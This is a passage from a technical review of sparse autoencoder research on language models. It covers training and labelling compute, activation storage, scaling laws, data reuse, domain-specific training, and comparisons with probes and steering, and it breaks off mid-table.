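Generating activations separately for each autoencoder takes more compute than training the autoencoder. Sharing one pass through the model among all the autoencoders reduces the compute for activations to almost nothing compared with training.

Even this leaves out failed and exploratory runs. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting them. Most individual runs took from under an hour to a few hours on one GPU, but the whole project used about 260 GPU-hours, including baselines and runs that were left out of the paper.

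### Storing or streaming the activations

Reusing activations requires storing them, and they take up far more space than text. He et al. estimate that a token takes 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 bytes as an activation in Llama 3.1 8B. The worked case would need 4.6 TB for a single layer at 32-bit precision. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum et al. needed about 100 TiB to store the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer.

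They still estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Storage also let them retrain an autoencoder whenever they wanted to try another sparsity setting. But reading the data fast enough is difficult, because an autoencoder is so shallow that it processes a batch in milliseconds. Training just one on Gemma 2 9B requires reading over 1 GiB per second. The team therefore set up servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to many training jobs. Jobs that ran at different speeds did not all see the same data in the same order, which matters little for a public release but could make a close comparison between two designs less reliable.

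He et al. generated activations during training instead of storing them on disk first. The language model fills a buffer with activations, and the autoencoder trains on them in random order because activations from the same document resemble one another. When half the buffer has been used, the model refills it. With this method, one A100 is enough to train an autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model. They estimate that storing the activations first would take about 2 TB of disk space and a read speed of 500 MB per second. The drawback is that they had to generate the same activations again for each autoencoder width. The method therefore suits a university group that wants a few autoencoders and knows its settings in advance, while a company that trains hundreds would do better to store the activations.

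### Labelling and scoring

Labelling latents can take more compute than all the earlier steps combined. In the method of Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B processes 40 snippets of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens in total, to describe one latent. At 2 FLOPs per weight per token, that takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per latent, compared with 1.4 × 10¹³ for training in the worked case. Describing all 73,728 latents would therefore take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, some 13 times as much as training them, before counting the instructions, the written descriptions and the scoring.

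Longer training can take more compute than describing the latents. Training an autoencoder on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B, for example, takes 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per latent, about twice as much as describing one. A smaller labelling model would reduce the compute needed for descriptions in proportion to its size, though the descriptions might be worse.

At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, reading the snippets for one latent costs about 0.13 cents, and reading those for the whole autoencoder in the worked case costs about $94. For the more than 30 million latents in Gemma Scope, the same calculation gives about $38,000.

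Researchers who only want to compare designs can label a sample of latents, which is enough to estimate an average. He et al. had GPT-4o describe and grade 128 latents from each of six autoencoders, using the 20 texts that activated each latent most strongly. They found no significant difference between TopK and the older L1 design. A sample is not enough for someone who needs to find the latent for a particular concept or know what every active latent on a token means.

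### Making each training step cheaper

A training step consists of six large matrix calculations, each costing 2dm FLOPs per token. One is the encoder's weighted sums, another is the decoder's, and the remaining four compute gradients. In a TopK autoencoder only k latents are active, so most of this work multiplies by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels, low-level routines for the GPU, that skip the inactive latents in five of the six calculations. The encoder's sums have to stay, because nobody knows which latents are the largest before computing them all. The cost per token falls from 12dm to

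2dm + 10dk

With k = 160 in the worked case, the computation is about a sixth of the original. The kernels don't change the result of training, and their only drawback is the effort of programming them. The speedup is probably less than sixfold, though, because GPUs are slower at picking out scattered entries than at multiplying full matrices. Mudide and colleagues report that, with these kernels, the encoder's arithmetic is the bottleneck for speed and storing the pre-activations is the bottleneck for memory.

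McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used the kernels for autoencoders that cover several layers at once. The decoder in these autoencoders connects every layer to every other, so the computation normally grows with the square of the number of layers. With the kernels, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The team did not find it worthwhile to extend the kernels to single-layer JumpReLU autoencoders at their scale. They also saved time by choosing the largest latents approximately, and a method that finds 75 to 97.5% of the true top k worked well.

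Mudide and colleagues go after the encoder's sums themselves. Their Switch autoencoder divides the latents among N small autoencoders, called experts, and a router sends each activation to just one of them. The router is a small layer that gives each expert a probability and picks the highest. Because it multiplies the chosen expert's output by that probability, training can adjust the router too, and an extra loss term keeps it from overusing a few experts. The cost per token is

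12dm/N + 6dN

The second part, for the router, is negligible. With 32 experts, the worked case would cost about a thirty-second as much.

The experiments used GPT-2 small, with about 820 million tokens and 32 active latents for the main scaling comparison. Switch autoencoders often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents to do so and reconstructed worse than TopK at equal width. The drop was small in the residual stream, where explained variance at layer 8 fell from 98.9% to 98.7% with eight experts, but for the output of the same layer's neurons it fell from 78.2% to 73.3%.

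Duplicated latents probably explain much of this. A feature can occur alongside many others, so several experts may each need a latent for it. In Switch autoencoders, 5 to 10% of latents had a near-copy (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with almost none in TopK autoencoders of the same width. Interpretation scores were similar when the two designs used equal compute. But duplication makes latents less monosemantic in the stricter sense, because only one expert runs on each token, so neither copy can fire on every instance of the feature. Mudide and colleagues did not test how this affects steering or tracing the model's computations.

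### The added cost of better designs

Some designs that improve latents require more computation per training step. The table shows operations per token for the worked case with 40 active latents, relative to an ordinary TopK autoencoder without special kernels.

| Design | FLOPs per token | Relative to TopK |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 12dm | 1 |
| TopK with sparse kernels | 2dm + 10dk | 0.17 |
| Switch, 32 experts | 12dm/32 | 0.03 |
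| Matryoshka | about 12dm | about 1 (1.5 in measured time) |
| Matching pursuit | at least 2dmk | at least 6.7 |

A program can build the nested reconstructions of a Matryoshka autoencoder in order, adding each group's contribution to the previous total, which takes hardly more arithmetic than one full reconstruction. Better programming might therefore remove part of the 50% extra training time that Bussmann and colleagues measured. Even the full 50% is a small increase for such a large drop in absorption.

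Matching pursuit takes a lot of compute because it compares the remainder with all m latents before each choice. With 40 active latents, the comparisons alone take 40 × 2dm FLOPs, almost seven times as many as an entire ordinary TopK step. With 160, they take 27 times as many as a TopK step. Sparse kernels would not help with these comparisons. The autoencoder also has to repeat them whenever it analyses a new text, whereas the Matryoshka overhead applies only during training.

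Training an autoencoder to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations takes extra computation, because gradients have to pass back through every layer of the model above the autoencoder. McDougall and colleagues therefore did this for only a few autoencoders, in a short phase at the end of ordinary training.

### Starting from an existing autoencoder

Many of a base model's internal directions probably survive fine-tuning into a chat model. McDougall and colleagues continued training their autoencoders for the base versions of Gemma 3 on conversations from the chat versions. They report that this speeds up convergence, though they don't say by how much. It also keeps the latents in the same order, so researchers can compare the two models latent by latent. But the new autoencoder may also inherit the old one's faults, such as absorbed features.

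Sometimes an autoencoder can be reused on a related model without further training. When He and colleagues applied their Llama 3.1 8B autoencoders unchanged to the chat version of the model, they found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. At layer 15, replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the chat model's loss by 0.090 on conversations, compared with 0.162 for the base model on ordinary text. The researchers warn that the smaller increase may only mean that chat text is easier to predict from imperfect activations.

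McDougall and colleagues also reused latents from single-layer autoencoders in autoencoders that span four layers. They collected the latents starting with the earliest layer. Each time they took one, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers so that the new autoencoder would not contain the same concept several times. They began with many active latents per token and lowered the number over 50,000 steps.

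The decoder vectors pointed in much the same directions at the end of training as at the start. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the borrowed latents were good approximations. This is weak evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues saw most decoder vectors stay close to their starting directions in an autoencoder that started from random vectors. Comparing the results with a multi-layer autoencoder trained from scratch for equally long would show whether starting from borrowed latents improves the final latents or only saves time.

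### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues trained a single set of 32,768 latents on four models from different developers, each with one to two billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The team aligned the models' tokens so that all four had processed the same text. They then scaled each model's latent values to equal size, added them up across the models and kept the 128 latents with the highest totals. They also trained each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations. In half of the training steps, they selected the latents using only one randomly chosen model's values, so that users could later run the autoencoder with just one model.

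Sharing an autoencoder does not reduce the compute needed for training. The shared autoencoder has 478 million weights, as many as four separate ones, and each training step decodes 16 times instead of four because it reconstructs every model's activations from each model's latents. The paper reports about four hours on one GPU for the main run, which seems too low. At the stated 11 minutes per pass through the data, the run's 62 passes would take over 11 hours. Four hours matches the 22 passes recorded in the paper's incomplete log.

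The saving comes afterwards, because one description can serve four models and a new model can be added without changing the existing latents. The team left out each of the four models in turn, then added it back by training only its encoder and decoder with the rest frozen. This took 45 to 49 minutes per model. When each model then selected its own latents, it kept 97 to 98% of the explained variance of a separate autoencoder, compared with an average of 96.6% for the four models trained together.

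How much labelling this saves depends on whether one description fits a shared latent in every model. When the team wrote one description per shared latent and tested it in each model, only 10.6% of the tests reached a high standard of clarity. The share for separate autoencoders was no better, at 4 to 10%, but the saving still applies to only a minority of latents. Descriptions that were clear in at least one model remained fairly clear on average across all four. Scores for how a latent affects the output were less consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, so a shared description is better evidence about when a latent fires than about how it affects the output.

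*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) shares more components between models. Small adapters translate each model's activations into a common form, and one autoencoder with a single encoder and decoder handles them all. Each model activates 32 latents on a given input, and any two models have about 24 of these in common, an overlap of about 60% (shared latents divided by all those active in either model). The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that the autoencoder had not been trained on.

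### What the public suites took

Most researchers avoid this computation by downloading autoencoders that a larger group has released. Gemma Scope, one such release, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues report that it used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind (2024) reports about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Both figures come to roughly 6 or 7 × 10²² FLOPs, about 30,000 times the compute in the worked example.

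Much of that went into wide autoencoders for the larger models. By the formula above, training one with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and training one with a million latents on 16 billion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁰. The smaller run was repeated for several levels of sparsity at three places in each of the 42 layers.

Google DeepMind (2025) gives the storage and parameter count for Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, lists the widths and layers of its autoencoders, so readers can work out their number and size.

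| Suite | Models | Autoencoders | Total parameters | Tokens per autoencoder | Activations stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | over 2,000 | hundreds of billions | 4 to 16 billion | about 20 PiB |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | not stated | over 1 trillion | not stated | about 110 PB |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | about 170 billion (calculated) | not stated | none |
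| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 (calculated) | about 250 billion (calculated) | not stated | not stated |

Some of these totals include related networks, such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing that input. Only the first suite comes with enough information to check its compute.

Downloading a trained autoencoder also means accepting someone else's settings. Llama Scope trains with 50 active latents per token, Qwen-Scope offers 50 or 100, and Gemma Scope 2 aims for between 10 and 150. Anyone who prefers Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of around 200 has to pay for new training runs.

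## What more latents, data and compute buy

Anyone training a new sparse autoencoder has to divide the compute between latents and tokens. Two large studies showed in 2024 that more of either predictably improves reconstruction. Later work, much of it from the autumn of 2026, found that adding latents or tokens can leave the meaning of individual latents no clearer, and sometimes makes it less clear.

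### The GPT-4 autoencoder

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. Its activations came from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They also trained many smaller autoencoders and fitted a formula to the error (one minus the explained variance) left once training had converged. For n latents, k of them active,

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

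The second term doesn't contain n, so no number of latents can reduce it. With 128 active latents the formula becomes

error = 2.14 · n^(−0.22) + 0.18

| Latents | Error, k = 32 | Error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 128, each doubling of the number of latents, n, removes 14% of the reconstruction error that can still be reduced. It also multiplies the training compute by about three, because the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65 and each token takes more compute in a wider autoencoder.

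A second formula covers runs that stop at the lowest error a given amount of compute can reach. In the published version, Gao and colleagues give it as

error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pretraining took. Halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Taken literally, an autoencoder as expensive as GPT-4 would still miss 15% of the variance, although that is an extrapolation far beyond the runs behind the fit. The two formulas also disagree about the floor, 0.09 or about 0.18, so its height is uncertain. Both fitted the data much better with a floor than without one.

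Replacing GPT-4's activations with the largest autoencoder's reconstructions made the model predict text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder has a loss recovered of 98.2%, so that measure can make reconstructions look better than they are.

Wider autoencoders generally did better on all four of the team's quality tests, which it ran mostly on GPT-2 small. The first test measured how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions. For the second, the team looked for the single latent that best solved each of 61 labelled tasks. The third measured how well short token patterns describe a latent. The fourth measured how narrowly a latent affects the output. Silencing one latent changed the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible output tokens, compared with 60% for a single entry of the residual stream.

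The second test comes closest to measuring whether a latent has a single meaning, but Korznikov and colleagues showed with random baselines that having more latents to choose from raises such scores by itself. Raising k improved scores on the second and fourth tests but made latents harder to describe by token patterns.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders

A month earlier, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The loss again fell as a power law of compute, and as compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps.

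The wider autoencoders had latents for rarer concepts. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team compared how often each name occurs in the training text with whether any latent represented it. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
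|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 3 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The widest autoencoder was 32 times as wide as the narrowest, but because of dead latents it could represent concepts only about 11 times rarer. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. The model could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest autoencoder. The reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

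Some of the extra latents represented new concepts, such as a group for earthquakes with no counterpart in the narrowest autoencoder. Others divided existing concepts more finely. San Francisco had one latent in the narrowest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven in the widest.

Templeton and colleagues thought their set of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself, and they called this untenable. They also warned that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, so a scaling law for the loss may not describe what researchers care about.

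### The price of rare concepts

A simple model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows why returns fall. It assumes the best case, in which every feature is a single direction and an autoencoder with N latents learns the N most common features, one latent each. If feature frequencies follow a power law, with the i-th most common feature occurring in proportion to i^(−1.5), the error from the missing features is proportional to N^(−0.5), so halving that error takes four times as many latents.

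With four times as many latents, the rarest feature covered is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer. If learning a feature takes a fixed number of examples, training needs eight times as many tokens. Compute grows with latents times tokens, so it rises 4 × 8 = 32-fold.

| Latents | Tokens | Compute | Error from missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 1/4 |
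| 64 | 512 | 32,768 | 1/8 |

The rule from Claude 3 Sonnet implies smaller increases in data and compute. If the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of live latents, four times the latents need four times the tokens and 16 times the compute. Gao and colleagues' runs converged with even less data, about 2.5 times the tokens for four times the latents. This is probably because rare features hardly affect the average reconstruction error, so training can appear to have converged before an autoencoder has learned them. Gao and colleagues add that their trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

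### Error that width does not remove

A floor in a fitted curve is only an extrapolation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error directly, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They measured how much of the error e = x − x̂ a fixed matrix B can predict from the activation:

e ≈ Bx

A missing feature causes error that a matrix B can predict from the input x. If the feature's direction f is at right angles to the other features and has no latent, the error contains (f · x) f, which is the same linear function of x on every token. B predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variation, depending on the autoencoder. The share was lower in wider autoencoders, as one would expect if they had latents for more of the features that narrower ones miss.

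The unpredictable part of the error, which the team calls nonlinear error, stayed about the same at every width in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B when L0 was fixed. If this pattern continues, widening will never remove the error in those layers. In other layers, it fell somewhat with width. Raising L0 lowered nonlinear error, just as a higher k lowers the floor in the GPT-4 formula.

To test whether the nonlinear error consists of features not yet learned, the team trained one new autoencoder on it and another on the rest of the error. The first failed to explain 59% of the variance and the second 54%, and the first one's latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretation. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. The nonlinear error damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

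A better encoder didn't help much either. When Engels and colleagues replaced the one-step encoder with a search over the same directions, total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part of the error barely changed. Wide and narrow autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens, so a small run can be used to predict where a large one will fail.

### Latents spent on curved features

Features that are curves or surfaces, like the circle of weekdays, can use up latents without adding concepts.

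Michaud and colleagues treat training as the division of a budget. Feature i occurs with frequency p_i and receives n_i of the N latents. Training minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

where L_i(n_i) is the loss on feature i when it has n_i latents. An ordinary feature gains nothing from a second latent. On a curved feature the loss may keep falling, say as n^(−β), and another latent for a common curve can then save more than a first latent for a rare concept.

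The outcome depends on how β compares with α, where frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), so that α was 0.5 in the calculation above. If β is larger, the number of features found keeps pace with the number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, using ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because all the other latents were used to represent that one feature.

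It is unclear whether this happens in real models, but the evidence leans against it. The value of 0.05 comes from artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where the feature always has the same strength. When strength varied, as it does in real features, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Latents crowded along a curve should also have nearly parallel arrows, but few live latents in Gemma Scope do.

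The team's estimate of α is also shaky. The team infers that α is between 0.5 and 0.7 from how steeply firing frequencies fall with rank in Gemma Scope. But the slopes it reports are −0.57 and −0.74, which would make α negative by the definition above, and that is the harmless case.

### Fresh activations or repeated ones

Training on more tokens can mean more updates to the weights or more variety in the activations, and most studies increase both at once. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, November 2026) separated the two by fixing the total number of activations shown during training at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion and varying how many were unique. The runs ranged from using every activation once to going through a small stored set 128 times. The main experiment covered 96 BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active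 latents.

Very small sets of unique activations clearly reduced explained variance. With 16,000 latents and a total of 128 million activations, it was 0.58 when 1 million were unique and 0.64 when all were. Beyond a certain set size, new activations were hardly better than repeated ones. For the total of 1.28 billion, the table shows the set sizes at which explained variance came within 0.005 of its best value. Each range runs from the smallest set that reached this level to the next size tested.

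| Latents | Unique activations needed | Best explained variance | Storage saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 to 40 million | 0.653 | 32 to 64 times |
| 32,000 | 40 to 80 million | 0.681 | 16 to 32 times |
| 64,000 | 80 to 160 million | 0.703 | 8 to 16 times |
| 128,000 | 160 to 320 million | 0.720 | 4 to 8 times |

That is roughly 1,200 to 2,400 unique activations per latent at every width. Explained variance levelled off in the same way in two other layers, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU, and on mathematical text and Python code.

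The team summarises the results in a formula. With D for the number of latents in thousands and M for the effective number of activations in millions,

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · M^(−0.477)

M gives repeated activations less weight than new ones, especially in wider autoencoders. Going through 20 million activations 64 times is equivalent to training once on about 470 million new ones with 16,000 latents, but only about 180 million with 128,000. The formula has a ceiling of 0.76, which leaves a minimum error of 0.24. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a minimum error of 0.20 for GPT-4 at the same number of active latents, so the two estimates are fairly close even though the studies are quite different.

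Replaying activations saves far more storage than compute. For Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, generating the activations took about as much compute as training on them, so replay could at most halve the total compute.

Reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether the stored set contains rare features. If tokens were independent, a feature with frequency p would be missing from a set of U activations with probability

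(1 − p)^U

Training on the same activations again cannot add a feature that is missing from them. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being missing from 20 million activations, and a 20% chance of being missing from 160 million.

On SAEBench, interpretation scores changed only modestly with the number of unique activations, and probing scores hardly changed. In autoencoders with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, absorption rose with more unique data, so the added variety improved reconstruction without making latents fire more consistently. Koriagin and colleagues trained each autoencoder only once and used an L0 of 32, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is low enough to mix features. The size of the effect may therefore differ in other settings.

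### Training on 1% of the usual data

A month earlier, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) had compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. It covered four autoencoder designs and three language models. The table shows results for autoencoders trained on randomly chosen activations from Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80.

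| Measure | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, BatchTopK | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Interpretation score, BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Probing, one latent, BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Absorption, BatchTopK | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Absorption, Matryoshka | 8% | 3% | 2% |

The team concludes that a small fraction of the usual data preserves most of an autoencoder's measured behaviour. This slightly overstates the result for reconstruction, where even a rise from 98% to 99% halves the remaining damage to the model's predictions.

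As training data grew from 5 to 500 million activations, absorption rose in nine of the ten ReLU, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of this width on Gemma 2 2B, but fell in both Matryoshka autoencoders. The training losses may explain the difference. Ordinary losses favour absorption, so longer training gives an autoencoder more opportunity to learn it, while the Matryoshka autoencoders' nested loss penalises it. If so, more data helps latents keep a single complete meaning only when the training loss already favours that.

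The individual latents changed much more than the scores did. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to match each small-data autoencoder with its reference.

| Activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

One latent in a small-data ReLU autoencoder responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its closest counterpart in the reference autoencoder responded to mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives, often followed by "than".

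Paulo and Belrose's runs on identical data, with different starting weights, shared only 30 to 42% of their latents, so 29% may not be far below what full data would give. But two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both autoencoders, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. If so, some of the agreement comes from those weights rather than from training. The team says it kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. With a fixed batch size, these can't both be true, so it is unclear whether the small-data runs took fewer steps.

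Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations for variety, by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. This gave higher interpretation scores than random choice in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. The method tends to pick unusually large activations, and those in the smallest Gemma set had an average length 29% above normal.

The higher scores may not mean better latents. The autoencoders trained on varied activations also had a lower L0 on ordinary text (for example, 51 active latents instead of 80), which often raises interpretation scores by itself. In the BatchTopK setting from the first table, absorption was 34% when the 50 million activations were chosen for variety and 12% when they were chosen at random, so the latents that were easier to describe missed more of the cases they should have covered.

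### Spending the budget on one subject

Restricting the training text to one subject makes that subject's rare concepts more common. Suppose a medical term occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text, and only in medical passages, which make up 1% of that text. In purely medical text, it occurs once in 100,000 tokens. A set of 50 million tokens then contains the term about 500 times instead of five. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, an autoencoder then needs about 100,000 live latents, instead of 10 million, to include one for the term.

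In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At equal L0, these autoencoders explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope and preserved the model's predictions better. Less of their error could also be predicted linearly from the activations, which suggests that they missed fewer features.

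The team ran the comparison on the same medical dataset it had used for training, which favours the medical autoencoders. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of entrance exam questions, so part of the gain may reflect the style of those questions rather than their medical content.

The latents were more specialised than Gemma Scope's. O'Neill and colleagues list examples including latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. Their examples from Gemma Scope include latents for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an". Scores for how well the descriptions predict firing are above 0.9 in both lists, so the restriction changed what the latents are about more than how predictably they fire. One of the medical latents, described only as a "lapse" feature, fires on the word "prolapse".

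Absorption barely affects such scores, so the latent for mononucleosis could also fail to activate on some mentions of the disease and still score close to its 1.00.

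## Comparison with probes, a model's own neurons and models trained to be sparse

Someone who only wants to detect mentions of mononucleosis can collect texts that mention the disease and texts that don't, and train a probe on the model's activations instead of using an autoencoder. Training a probe takes very little computing, and the labels define the concept directly. In 2025 three groups compared sparse autoencoders with such simple methods, and the autoencoders nearly always did worse. Other researchers now doubt that autoencoders are needed even for exploring a model, because its own neurons may be easier to interpret than they once seemed.

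### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary classifiers with SAE classifiers on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether ChatGPT wrote a text. The team ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the last token's activation at layer 20. The ordinary classifiers used this activation directly, while the SAE classifiers used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope, selected much as in SAEBench.

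Anyone who tries enough autoencoders will by luck find one that beats the ordinary classifier on a given dataset. The team therefore simulated a researcher who must choose a method before seeing the test results. The researcher tries five ordinary methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and records its test score. The researcher then repeats the process with SAE classifiers added to the five methods. If SAE classifiers are useful, the second test score should be higher on average.

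It was slightly lower. The researcher would have picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and on balance these choices didn't improve the result.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help when data is poor, rather than plentiful and clean, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the sample. They cut the training sets to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Latents gave no meaningful improvement on average under any of these conditions. They often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, where the score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. It scored only 0.64 on French versions of the prompts, because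 it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest value over all tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latents beat the ordinary classifiers on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. But only the latents had access to the whole text in a useful form. The figure fell to 8.7% against ordinary classifiers that learn which tokens to use. The team's blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that this was a pattern in the project, with promising results for autoencoders disappearing whenever the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

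The same study tested whether better training had made latents more useful. It compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU autoencoder to Matryoshka, using autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This fits the SAEBench results, where the designs scored almost the same on sparse probing.

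Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a single safety task, which was recognising users who want help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. The hardest test used different datasets and jailbreaks, and included harmful-looking texts with innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

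An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 0.999 even on the unfamiliar test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar test, although the team had predicted it would do better. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder discards some of the information, and no choice of latents can recover it. When the team trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar test.

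Smith and colleagues list other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, the autoencoder may lack some of the relevant latents, or the latents may not be clean. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in an online discussion of the report that such experiments hardly test autoencoders. He argued that even if latents matched the model's concepts perfectly, a classifier built on a few of them wouldn't necessarily generalise better than an ordinary probe. This is a fair objection to the comparison of classifiers, but it doesn't explain why information is missing from the reconstructions.

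The DeepMind team concluded that autoencoders are unlikely to transform interpretability and moved most of its effort to other work. It also considered other groups' failures and known faults such as absorption when making this decision. The team called the Matryoshka design an encouraging exception because a fairly small change to the loss had made real progress on a known fault.

### Steering a model towards a concept

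In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders. A language model wrote the positive examples for each concept, and the methods that need labels were trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them positive.

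The simplest labelled method is the difference in means:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The dot product of a new activation with v detects the concept, and adding a multiple of v to the activation while the model generates text steers the model. A latent works in much the same way, using its encoder row for detection and its decoder vector for steering.

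A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but if any grade is zero, the score is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

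| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
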